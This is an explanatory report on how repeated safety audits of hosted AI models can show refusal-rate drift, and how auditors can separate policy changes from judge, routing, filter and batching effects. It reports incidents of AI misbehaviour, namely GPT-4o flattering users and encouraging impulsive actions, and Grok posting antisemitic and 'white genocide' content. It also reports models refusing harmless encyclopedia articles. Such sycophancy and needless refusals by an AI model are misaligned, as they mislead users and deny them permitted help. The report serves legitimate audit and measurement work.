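# Temporal drift in deployed AI safety policies and the comparison of repeated safety audits

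## Repeated safety audits and what can change between them

A safety audit of a hosted AI model tests how the model responds to requests that it should refuse or handle with care. The model runs on its provider's computers, so the auditor, like any other customer, can only send it text and read the text that comes back. Auditors repeat these tests because providers keep changing what they serve, and an earlier result may not describe the service people use today. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". Some rules still accept older results. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year.

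Suppose a service refuses 92% of a list of harmful requests in a March audit, and 85% when the same audit is repeated in June. The seven-point drop may mean that the service has become less safe, but it can also occur when the provider has changed nothing, or has even tightened its rules.

### How an audit produces a number

An auditor starts with a fixed list of prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used 876 harmful requests from two public collections. A script sends each prompt to the provider's programming interface (API), along with a model identifier that specifies which model to use, and stores the reply. A judge then labels the reply. The judge is often a second language model with a written rubric, but it may be a keyword rule or a person. Larsen's rubric had three labels: refusal, partial answer with caveats, and full compliance. The refusal rate is the share of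 replies labeled as refusals.

Tests of skill follow much the same steps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out these steps in order, though it formally excludes refusal testing from its scope. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

Each refusal rate needs a confidence interval because rerunning the audit would give a slightly different count by chance. Suppose the invented audit has 400 prompts, with 368 refusals in March (92%) and 340 in June (85%). The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p from n answers is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about ±2.7 percentage points for March and ±3.5 for June.

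### The layers behind an identifier

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make into three layers. The model layer contains the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Further training changes them, and so does quantization, which stores them at lower precision. The system layer contains what surrounds the weights, including the system prompt (standing instructions hidden from the user), safety classifiers that block requests or answers, search and other tools, and the routing rules that decide which model gets a request. The surface layer includes differences between a provider's chatbot and its API.

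A safety policy, the set of rules for what the system refuses, redirects or answers, can be implemented at any of these levels. Training can change the model's weights so that it refuses a request, and a classifier outside the model can block the same request. Routing can also implement part of the policy. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, by October 2025 ChatGPT's router was sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to particular models.

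The auditor controls the model identifier, which can be a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot names one fixed version of the model, while an alias points to a version that the provider can replace with a newer one at any time. For example, OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to a model currently in use in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records its release on 28 May 2026 and updates on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so three updates would separate an audit in early June from a repeat in mid-October. Google moves its "latest" aliases with every new release and promises two weeks' notice by email.

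A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Older Claude snapshots carry a date, and the same name without the date is an alias. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, the undated name is the snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page recommends snapshots for consistent behaviour but lists only one undated name. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five documented an identifier that customers can pin, and only two published a central list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to.

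Pinning a snapshot fixes the weights but not everything around them, and the parts that can still change matter a good deal for a safety audit. Anthropic names safety classifiers, the request router and the sampling logic among the parts that can change under an unchanged identifier. Facchini calls this version drift, and distinguishes it from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

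### Why one prompt gets more than one answer

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. The temperature is a setting in the request. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the draw favour the most likely token more strongly. If the only possible first tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure", and the raw score of "Sorry" is higher by 2, the answer opens with "Sorry" 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

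Larsen measured how consistently models refuse the same prompt. Four small open models answered each of the 876 prompts twenty times, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draw) at each of four temperatures. Across the models, 18% to 28% of prompts received at least two different labels. The range was 13% to 24% at temperature 1 alone and 5% to 12% at temperature zero. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature zero to rounding in the graphics processors' arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. On hosted models, the way the provider batches requests adds further variation. Most hosted models are also far larger than the ones Larsen tested, so these percentages should not be assumed to apply to them. Stability varied widely by topic. By Larsen's measure, 89% of requests touching on copyright were unstable, the highest share of any topic, while no self-harm requests were.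 An audit with many borderline requests will therefore be noisier than one made up of flagrant requests.

Auditors cannot always turn the temperature down, either. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature at all.

Each prompt has its own probability of refusal, and a wave (one complete run of the audit) estimates the average of those probabilities over the list. Safety benchmarks typically take a single answer per prompt, as *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) observes. One answer per prompt can be enough to estimate the average, but it gives almost no information about any one prompt's probability of refusal.

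How wide the interval should be depends on what the auditor wants to generalise to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The usual formula allows for chance in which prompts were chosen, so it suits the wider universe but gives too wide an interval for the fixed list. Suppose the system always refuses 360 of the 400 prompts and refuses each of the other 40 one time in five. The expected rate is again 92%, but only the results for those 40 prompts can vary, so the interval shrinks from ±2.7 percentage points to ±1.2. This smaller noise applies when two audit waves use the same list.

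All of this assumes that the probabilities stay constant during an audit wave. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, point out that if the probabilities shift partway through, more samples do not help. The average then mixes two states of the system, and its value depends on when the auditor sampled.

### The difference as a sum

The gap between two waves has six possible parts:

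June rate − March rate = weights + safety policy + serving conditions + time cycle + instrument + sampling noise

Each part is the number of points by which that one thing moved the rate.

The weights part covers changes in refusals that are a side effect of training for another purpose. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected more content flags. The safety-policy part covers changes to the rules themselves, wherever the provider enforces them. This includes policy changes made by retraining the weights, as when OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to recognise signs of distress. An outside auditor can seldom tell such retraining from a side effect of other training.

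Serving conditions are the hardware, software, batching and load under which the system computes an answer, and can reasonably include the provider's default settings. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and unintentionally shortened that of the "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February. An audit of the "Extended" setting in late January would have measured a system that OpenAI never intended to offer. The time cycle is recurring variation, such as a difference between Sunday night and Tuesday afternoon. Tschisgale and Wulff found such a pattern in one model's scores on a physics task.

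The instrument consists of the auditor's prompts, settings, parsing code and judge. Changes to it can shift the results substantially. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured harmful-response rate of a single model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the judge's prompt. Across the models in that study, most of the variation came from rewording the judge's prompt without changing its structure. In Larsen's results, one judge model labelled 83.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers as refusals, while another with the same rubric labelled 79.3% as refusals. Switching between those judges from one wave to the next would have produced nearly four points of apparent drift in an unchanged model.

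The parts add up exactly to the total change in the rate if one imagines swapping June's components into March's system one at a time and recording the rate after each swap. But the size of each part can depend on the order of the swaps. New weights that answer more harmful requests will hardly change the rate if a filter already blocks those requests, but may change it a lot without the filter. So a claim that "the policy change was worth eight points" always depends on the state of the rest of the system.

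Changes between audits can also cancel each other out. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared runs from June and August under one fixed model identifier. One component of the measured bias had halved and a related one had not changed, so a single summary score could have missed the change. Similarly, if two audits both found a refusal rate of 92%, that would be weak evidence that nothing had changed between them.

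### Three histories behind 92% and 85%

In the invented audit the drop is 7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 11.4 by the usual formula. Chance alone is a poor explanation. But the interval allows only for sampling noise, and a longer list of prompts would narrow it without touching the other five parts. Here are three ways in which the same two numbers could have arisen, in percentage points (one point is four prompts):

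| Part of the difference | Loosened rule | New judge | Moved alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Safety policy | −8 | 0 | +4 |
| Serving conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time cycle | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Instrument | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Sampling noise | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −7 | −7 | −7 |

In May, the provider loosened its rule to allow answers to questions about prescription drugs, and the system now answers 32 prompts that it used to refuse. Four borderline prompts changed from answered to refused by chance.

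The auditor's old judge model, which counted a partial answer with warnings as a refusal, went out of service. Its replacement does not count such answers as refusals, so 24 answers get new labels even though the provider changed nothing.

In the case of the moved alias, the refusal rate fell even though the provider tightened its safety policy. The alias the auditor called now points to a newer model, which complies with 36 more of the requests. The provider noticed and added a filter that catches 16 of those 36. The June wave also ran at a different hour from the March one.

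An auditor cannot distinguish these cases from the scores of 92 and 85 alone. Doing so requires further evidence, such as the stored answers from March or a comparison system run alongside the audited one. Without it, the auditor can report the drop but not its cause. The essay *Version Drift* makes the same distinction between "Performance declined on this task under these conditions", which the evidence can support, and a statement about what the provider did to the model, which it usually cannot.

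### When drift is the finding and when it is a confounder

A confounder is something that differs between two audit waves and affects the score, but is not what the comparison is meant to measure. Whether a policy change is a confounder therefore depends on the question the comparison is meant to answer.

A regulator may ask whether the service is still as safe as it was in March. Users interact with the whole deployed system, so the answer should include the total effect of changes in weights, policy and serving conditions. That total is −8 under the loosened rule, 0 with the new judge and −5 with the moved alias. Only the effects of the instrument, the hour of the audit and noise need to be excluded. For this question, an alias may be a better audit target than a pinned snapshot, because it follows the product as the provider updates it, while a snapshot can keep passing the test after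 most users have moved to something else.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) present an audit that measures drift itself. Their system, AI Watchman, prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and tracks refusals over time. They report that it can detect unannounced changes in company policy.

The same numbers could mislead a researcher comparing two attacks (ways of rewording harmful requests so that a model will answer them). If the model refused 92% of requests under attack A in March, and 85% under attack B in June with the same model identifier, B looks stronger by seven points. But if the provider loosened a rule in May and that lowered refusals by eight points, B is no better than A, and its apparent advantage comes from when it was tested. The policy change that the regulator was looking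 for is a confounder here, as is anything else besides the attack that contributed to the difference.

The same problem affects comparisons of two models tested on different dates. Here the researcher wants to measure the difference in weights, so a pinned snapshot of each model is the right thing to test. But if the provider put a classifier in front of all its models between the two dates, the model tested later will still look safer than it is.

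## Finding out which safety rules changed between two audits

Stored answers from both audits can help show which rule changed, because retraining the model, editing the system prompt, tightening a filter and adding a routing rule tend to affect different prompts in different ways. Providers also publish some changes with dates, which an auditor can compare with the audit dates.

### What each kind of change does to the answers

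Retraining can change the model's response to any prompt in the list. Refusal rates are most likely to change for prompts that the model used to refuse about half the time. The length and tone of ordinary answers also often change.

An edit to the system prompt needs no training and takes effect as soon as the provider deploys it. It may change how the model handles a single topic or the tone of every answer. An audit run through the API can miss such an edit because providers write the system prompts for their chatbots, while developers who use the API usually write their own.

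A safety filter typically gives each text a score and blocks it above some threshold. Suppose 30 of an audit's 400 prompts score between 0.6 and 0.8, and a provider lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. The filter now blocks those 30 prompts. If the model was already refusing 18 of them, the audit records only 12 more refusals, which raises the refusal rate by three percentage points. Results for the other prompts stay the same. A new version of a filter can have a much larger effect. When Dai and colleagues ran the same 3,774 queries through two versions of OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that developers can call separately, the older version flagged 12 and the newer one flagged 90.

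Blocked requests may return an error code instead of an answer from the model. DeepSeek's error reads "Content Exists Risk", and one of GPT-5's begins "Invalid prompt". If the auditor's script discards errors as failed calls, a stricter filter removes refusals from the count.

Routing changes only the answers to requests that the provider sends to a different model. Suppose a provider starts sending a tenth of the audit's prompts to a stricter model, which refuses 95% of them where the old one refused 70%. The overall refusal rate rises by 0.10 × (95 − 70) = 2.5 percentage points. The rerouted answers may also differ in length and style, which can help the auditor spot them.

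### Fewer refusals without more harm

A provider can also keep the same limits on harmful content but change how the system declines. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had trained earlier models mainly to decide whether to comply or refuse. It trained GPT-5 with "safe completions", a method that focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. The model can give a general or partial answer to a request that an earlier model would have refused outright. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

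These answers mislead a judge that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". The invented audit of 400 harmful prompts could have gone from 92% to 85% for this reason alone:

| Answers to 400 harmful prompts | March | June, equal harm | June, less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a refusal phrase | 368 | 340 | 340 |
| Safe partial or redirected answer | 0 | 28 | 40 |
| Harmful content | 32 | 32 | 20 |
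| Refusal rate from phrases | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| Rate of harmful content | 8% | 8% | 5% |

In the last column the system has become safer, but the phrase-matching judge still shows a seven-point drop. The auditor can avoid this error by labelling harmful content separately from refusal and relabelling March's stored answers the same way.

Phrase lists can also make the opposite error, counting an answer as a refusal. GPT-5 responded to Dai and colleagues that it could not repeat a Wikipedia article on ethnic stereotypes verbatim, and then summarised it. A phrase list counts this as a refusal whatever the summary contains. Refusals also vary in form. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that some were very short and unexplained while others cited legal, policy or safety reasons.

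In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a passage from Wikipedia's article on Taiwan. In April, it instead replied with a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A phrase-matching judge would record a refusal in February and an answer in April, although DeepSeek did not repeat the passage either time.

### Changes the providers documented

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In its post about a February 2025 revision that put more weight on "intellectual freedom", OpenAI said it would not write a blog post for every later update, so auditors have to compare the published versions themselves. The revision of 18 August 2026 clarified the principles for relational conversations with teenagers and the handling of false premises, according to OpenAI's release notes. It also removed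 guidance for models from before the reasoning era.

An auditor can test whether such a revision affected the model's answers. If prompts with false premises get different answers after August, and prompts under unrevised rules do not, the new rule is a plausible cause. Without that comparison, the document's date is weak evidence, because the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and a deployed model's behaviour may change before or after OpenAI publishes a rule.

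The system behind a single model name can change several times within a week. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier model the next day. Free users had the old model back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Audits on 24 April and 1 May could have found no difference. An audit between those dates might also have missed the problem if it counted only refusals, because the fault was excessive agreement.

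This was one of many changes under the GPT-4o name. Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, noted that ChatGPT's version had received five major updates since its launch. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to fix the problem through both training and system prompts. A later audit would have had trouble telling which of the two caused an improvement.

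The clearest cases of prompt changes come from Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a code update had added old instructions to the bot's prompt for 16 hours, and that the underlying language model was not the cause. Outsiders could not have confirmed either explanation from the posts alone. An API audit of the same model would probably have missed both incidents.

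Rules may also depend on who is asking. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved security defenders. If approval lets users get answers to more questions about software vulnerabilities, an auditor who gains approval between two audits will see a policy change that ordinary customers do not.

### Three changes found from outside in 2026

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) found three changes that a user would have had difficulty noticing. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic to score 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms through their ordinary chat interfaces. The study concerned political judgments, but the same kinds of change could alter a safety score.

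Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface on 27 September. After that, the average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 to 90 characters, and average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Mistral's release notes described the move only as happening in phases from 14 September, so an auditor could not use them to find out when a particular account had switched.

Vasilyev asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it judged twice as many actions to have no lasting effect. A model's report about itself is unreliable, but this one changed on the same days as the model's other answers. Vasilyev takes this as a sign that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under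 the same name.

Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September, but there was no such clue in its case. On those days it scored 8% of actions as having no effect at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with 2.5% or less at other times. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July, which is evidence against a documented prompt edit, but routing, new weights or other settings could have caused the change.

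Vasilyev chose those five days after seeing the data, which can make a chance pattern look meaningful. The study therefore also compared all days before the release with all days from the release onwards, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. Audits on 13 and 30 September would have missed the episode.

### AI Watchman's method and results

Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to detect such changes in refusals. They took 401 social issues from the Pew Research Center's research topics and added 20 topics that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. Pew is a US polling organisation. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these 421 topics, which span 52 categories, and fixed each article at one revision so that later edits could not affect the results.

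The system sends each model the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of an encyclopedia article. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase from a list made for that model. Encyclopedia articles should rarely break a safety rule, so a high refusal rate suggests that the model blocks too much. In an audit of harmful requests, by contrast, a high refusal rate is usually desirable.

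New rounds start every two weeks and take about ten days, except for the moderation endpoint, which has a weekly round. Each answer carries the date its batch finished, so a change dated 1 September may have happened in late August.

Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of the texts, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Rates differed widely by topic. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the material on sensitive Chinese topics, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of it. GPT-4.1 most often refused articles about US political figures.

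The rates for individual rounds need more care:

| Model | Round finished (2025) | Queries | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 August | 2,650 | 95 | 3.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 August | 3,774 | 183 | 4.85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 September | 3,774 | 194 | 5.14% |
| GPT-5 | 15 August | 3,774 | 29 | 0.77% |
| GPT-5 | 29 August | 2,650 | 28 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5 | 2 September | 3,774 | 44 | 1.17% |
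| DeepSeek (English) | 14 August | 3,774 | 96 | 2.54% |
| DeepSeek (English) | 29 August | 1,480 | 69 | 4.66% |

The apparent near-doubling of DeepSeek's rate in two weeks must have come almost entirely from which queries were in the incomplete round. DeepSeek was very consistent in English, with only seven articles receiving both an answer and a refusal over the whole study. GPT-4.1's first round in the table was also incomplete, and its average of 3.9% is lower than the rate in either of its complete rounds.

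The procedure also changed during the study. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of the 166 refusals were on the grounds that the text was too long to repeat. From 15 August 2025, the system cut such texts to their first 19,000 characters and tried again, counting a refusal only if the second attempt failed.

This complicates one of the study's main findings, a substantial fall in refusals. To imitate what ChatGPT users would see, Dai and colleagues combined the moderation endpoint with GPT-4.1 for July and with GPT-5 from August. The July answers came before the retry rule. If retries had succeeded for half of the 103 length refusals, the 166 refusals would have fallen to about 115 with no change in the model. GPT-5 also needed an almost entirely new phrase list, and the count leaves out indirect refusals, which GPT-5 gives more often.

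Length matters even in the September rounds, when the retry rule covered both models. It was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Applying those shares to the September rates and removing the length refusals lowers GPT-4.1's rate from 5.14% to about 1.6% and GPT-5's from 1.17% to about 1.1%. The stated reason may be wrong, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of articles longer than some it refused. Still, most of the difference between the two models may have little to do with rules about social issues.

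### Testing the explanations for Israel and abortion

Between the rounds of 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have responded to outside pressure during conflict and ceasefire talks in Gaza.

The retry rule applied to both rounds, so it cannot explain the rise, but the small number of articles might. AI Watchman has about ten articles per topic and requests each one once per round, so the increase amounts to roughly four articles. If four articles change their result and each is equally likely to change in either direction, all four will change in the same direction one time in eight. With 421 topics, some jumps of this kind are likely even without a new rule. GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent of the models, with 173 articles that it sometimes repeated and sometimes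 refused.

The August round was also missing 1,124 queries, so the two percentages may not cover the same articles. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no similar rise, which is evidence against a rule for all of OpenAI's products, though the company could have changed GPT-4.1 alone. A first check would be to count the new refusals that cited length.

The evidence on abortion is stronger. In the round that finished on 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate in this category rose from 0% to 20% because it refused the articles "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1 reached 30% about a week later. Dai and colleagues then repeated several of the prompts 100 times each. "History of abortion" drew a refusal every time, and "Abortion" drew an explicit refusal 88 times. "Anti-abortion movements", which GPT-4.1 had not refused in any regular round, drew 75 refusals. An unrelated control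 article, "Skilled worker", drew none.

So GPT-4.1's refusals were not a fluke of single answers. It is harder to establish whether they had increased, because there are no sets of 100 repeated runs from August for comparison. If GPT-4.1 had always had a 75% chance of refusing "Anti-abortion movements", there would have been only about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) of it not refusing in either of the two earlier complete rounds. That supports Dai and colleagues' conclusion that refusals probably increased. But in the 12 runs where GPT-4.1 did not explicitly refuse "Abortion", it did not repeat the article either. Some earlier replies that AI Watchman counted as answers may also have been indirect refusals, in which case part of the increase was a change in wording.

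The suggested cause is much less certain. Dai and colleagues point to a Texas bill against the distribution of abortion medication, which was in the national news that week. Lawmakers passed it on 3 September, a day after the GPT-5 round finished, so only the debate before the vote could have influenced those answers. GPT-5's refusals mentioned "potentially dangerous procedural details" and dosages, which would also fit a stricter rule on all medical instructions. These stated reasons cannot settle which explanation is right, because a model's account of its own behaviour provides only clues, as the Oversight Board warns. It would have been useful to test articles that give doses of unrelated drugs, since a rise in refusals there too would have made a general medical rule the better explanation.

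Metaxa and Engler (2026) report in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that GPT-5's rate returned to its earlier level a week later. A short-lived rule or chance variation on two articles could produce this pattern. They write that such observations "cannot prove a definitive causal link". Metaxa also worked on AI Watchman.

More repetition would help, but Dai and colleagues estimate that it could raise costs a hundredfold, and a single GPT-5 round cost $150 to $210. Repeating only the suspicious prompts would be far cheaper. At the same cost per query, 100 repeats of ten articles would cost about $40 to $55.

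### Changes between model versions

Much of the research on drift compares different versions of a model. The best-known early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The March version of GPT-4 answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions and the June version answered 5%, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. The versions were separate dated snapshots, so the study showed that OpenAI's newer models behaved differently, which mattered to anyone using an alias that moved from one to the other. It did not show that any snapshot had changed after its release.

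In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons with open models that they ran themselves, so no provider's hidden prompt, filter or router could affect the results. They tested three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 items per benchmark and three wordings of each prompt.

The average absolute change in scores from one generation to the next was 8.00 percentage points. To estimate how much change chance alone would produce, Fan and colleagues pooled the results of all three generations and simulated scores with a constant underlying rate. The simulated scores changed by an average of 2.22 points. The simulation treats the results as independent, which they are not, so the comparison gives a sense of scale but is not a formal significance test.

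The newer generation scored worse in 47.5% of the comparisons. On a modified version of XSTest, a benchmark of when models should refuse, Gemma's score rose from 64.2% to 77.0% over three generations, while Qwen's fell from 74.2% to 63.7%. Moving an alias to a different model could plausibly shift an audit's results by several points, even if the provider left its filters and system prompt alone. The shift may be quite different in size for commercial services, because Fan and colleagues tested only models with up to 12 billion parameters and altered four of the five benchmarks.

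A new version can also change which users get an answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations with simulated users of different political identities. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question and to the first follow-up pressing for one. After a second follow-up, it took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones, higher rates than for other groups. Grok 4.3 showed a different pattern across groups, which a single refusal rate for all users could hide. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because the February conversations had been saved.

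In *Changing Tunes* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) compared 4,000 answers and likewise found that newer GPT versions appeared less left-leaning. The increase in hedging matters for a safety audit because some judges label a heavily qualified answer as a partial refusal.

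The shifts in the 36-week study often coincided with new releases, so new versions may explain much of the drift, though perhaps not all of it. Cen and colleagues (2025) questioned twelve models nearly every day during the 2024 US election season and saw both slow drift and sudden steps. Vasilyev notes that some of those steps matched no known update. Testing a pinned snapshot alongside the newest model would help separate the effects of a new version from other causes. If only the newest model's answers shift, the new version is the likely cause, while a shift in both suggests a change in something they share, such as a filter or the auditor's own judge.

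## Checking how the model was served: batching, latency and failed calls

A model can return different answers even when the provider hasn't changed its weights or safety policy, because the hardware and software that run the model affect its arithmetic. Most of these differences are small and behave like random noise. Others come from faults or settings that last for days and can push a refusal rate in one direction. Slow and failed calls can also change the score when the model's behavior hasn't changed, because the score depends on how the auditor's script handles missing answers.

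### Why temperature zero can still give several answers

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1230 + 4 makes 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and the same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again gives 1230 but the second gives 8, and the total of 1238 rounds to 1240. (The exact answer is 1242.) Three digits is close to the precision of many models, which run in a 16-bit format called bf16 that keeps between two and three decimal digits. In a demonstration in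 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

Serving software processes requests from many customers together in a batch. Small programs called kernels do the sums on the graphics processor. When the batch is large, each of the processor's cores can work through complete sums for one request. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals, as with the pairs above. The order of additions for a request therefore depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

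The batch can also affect the rounding indirectly, because the serving software may switch to a different kernel when the batch grows (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Detent*). A server also groups the sums differently when it still has part of the prompt cached from an earlier request, which is likely in an audit that sends the same prompt repeatedly.

A language model's calculations are repeatable as long as the batch is the same, but a customer can neither see nor control the batch. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects many engineers' explanation that language model results vary because parallel cores add numbers in whatever order they finish.

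### When a rounding difference changes a refusal

Rounding differences usually leave the answer unchanged, but they can change it when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose that after a harmful request the token "I", as in "I can't help with that", has a score of 18.52 and the token "Sure" has 18.51. At temperature zero the model picks "I" and refuses. In a different batch, rounding raises the score of "Sure" to 18.53, and the answer begins with "Sure". Each later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the answer will probably comply.

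At temperature 1, the same change would only lower the chance of starting with "I" from 50.25% to 49.75%. With a flagrant request, "I" might lead by 5 points instead of 0.01, and a change of 0.02 would make almost no difference at either temperature. Some interfaces return token probabilities, which lets an auditor see near-ties directly.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

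A refusal usually shows in the first few words, so it has less room to diverge than a long biography. Reasoning models have more room to diverge because they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and change its accuracy. In an experiment by Xin and colleagues, varying only the server load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5%.

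*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) directly tested whether batching changes refusals. The first experiment gave three small open models the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature zero. By automatic scoring, 0.51% of the safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of the labels on ordinary test questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 genuine. Most of the others were scoring errors, for example when the model refused both times in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or less than one prompt in a list of 400.

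A follow-up with 15 models found rates from 0% to 2.39%. At the highest rate, about ten of 400 prompts would change. Even if they all changed in the same direction, batching would move the refusal rate by only 2.4 points, too little to explain the invented audit's drop from 92% to 85%. The models were small, though, and a hosted reasoning model could behave differently.

Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In a separate test that mixed different kinds of requests on one server, 28 of 31 changes were towards less safe answers. Batching can therefore change answers mostly in one direction, so a one-sided shift is weak evidence that a provider has altered its rules, unless many more answers changed than batching would produce.

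Larsen's figures are much higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.5% of prompts received more than one label at temperature zero. But Larsen counted a prompt as changed if any of five answers differed, used three labels instead of two, and used a language model as judge. Many of Kadadekar's apparent changes were scoring errors, so some of Larsen's probably were too.

Larsen's full experiment varied the seed and the temperature for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and is more useful for showing which prompts are unstable. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Prompts with words such as "bomb" or "kill" got somewhat more consistent labels (a correlation of 0.18), and prompts of several sentences got less consistent ones (−0.21), though both correlations were weak. Consistency also did not guarantee safety, since Gemma was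 the most consistent of the four but had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%.

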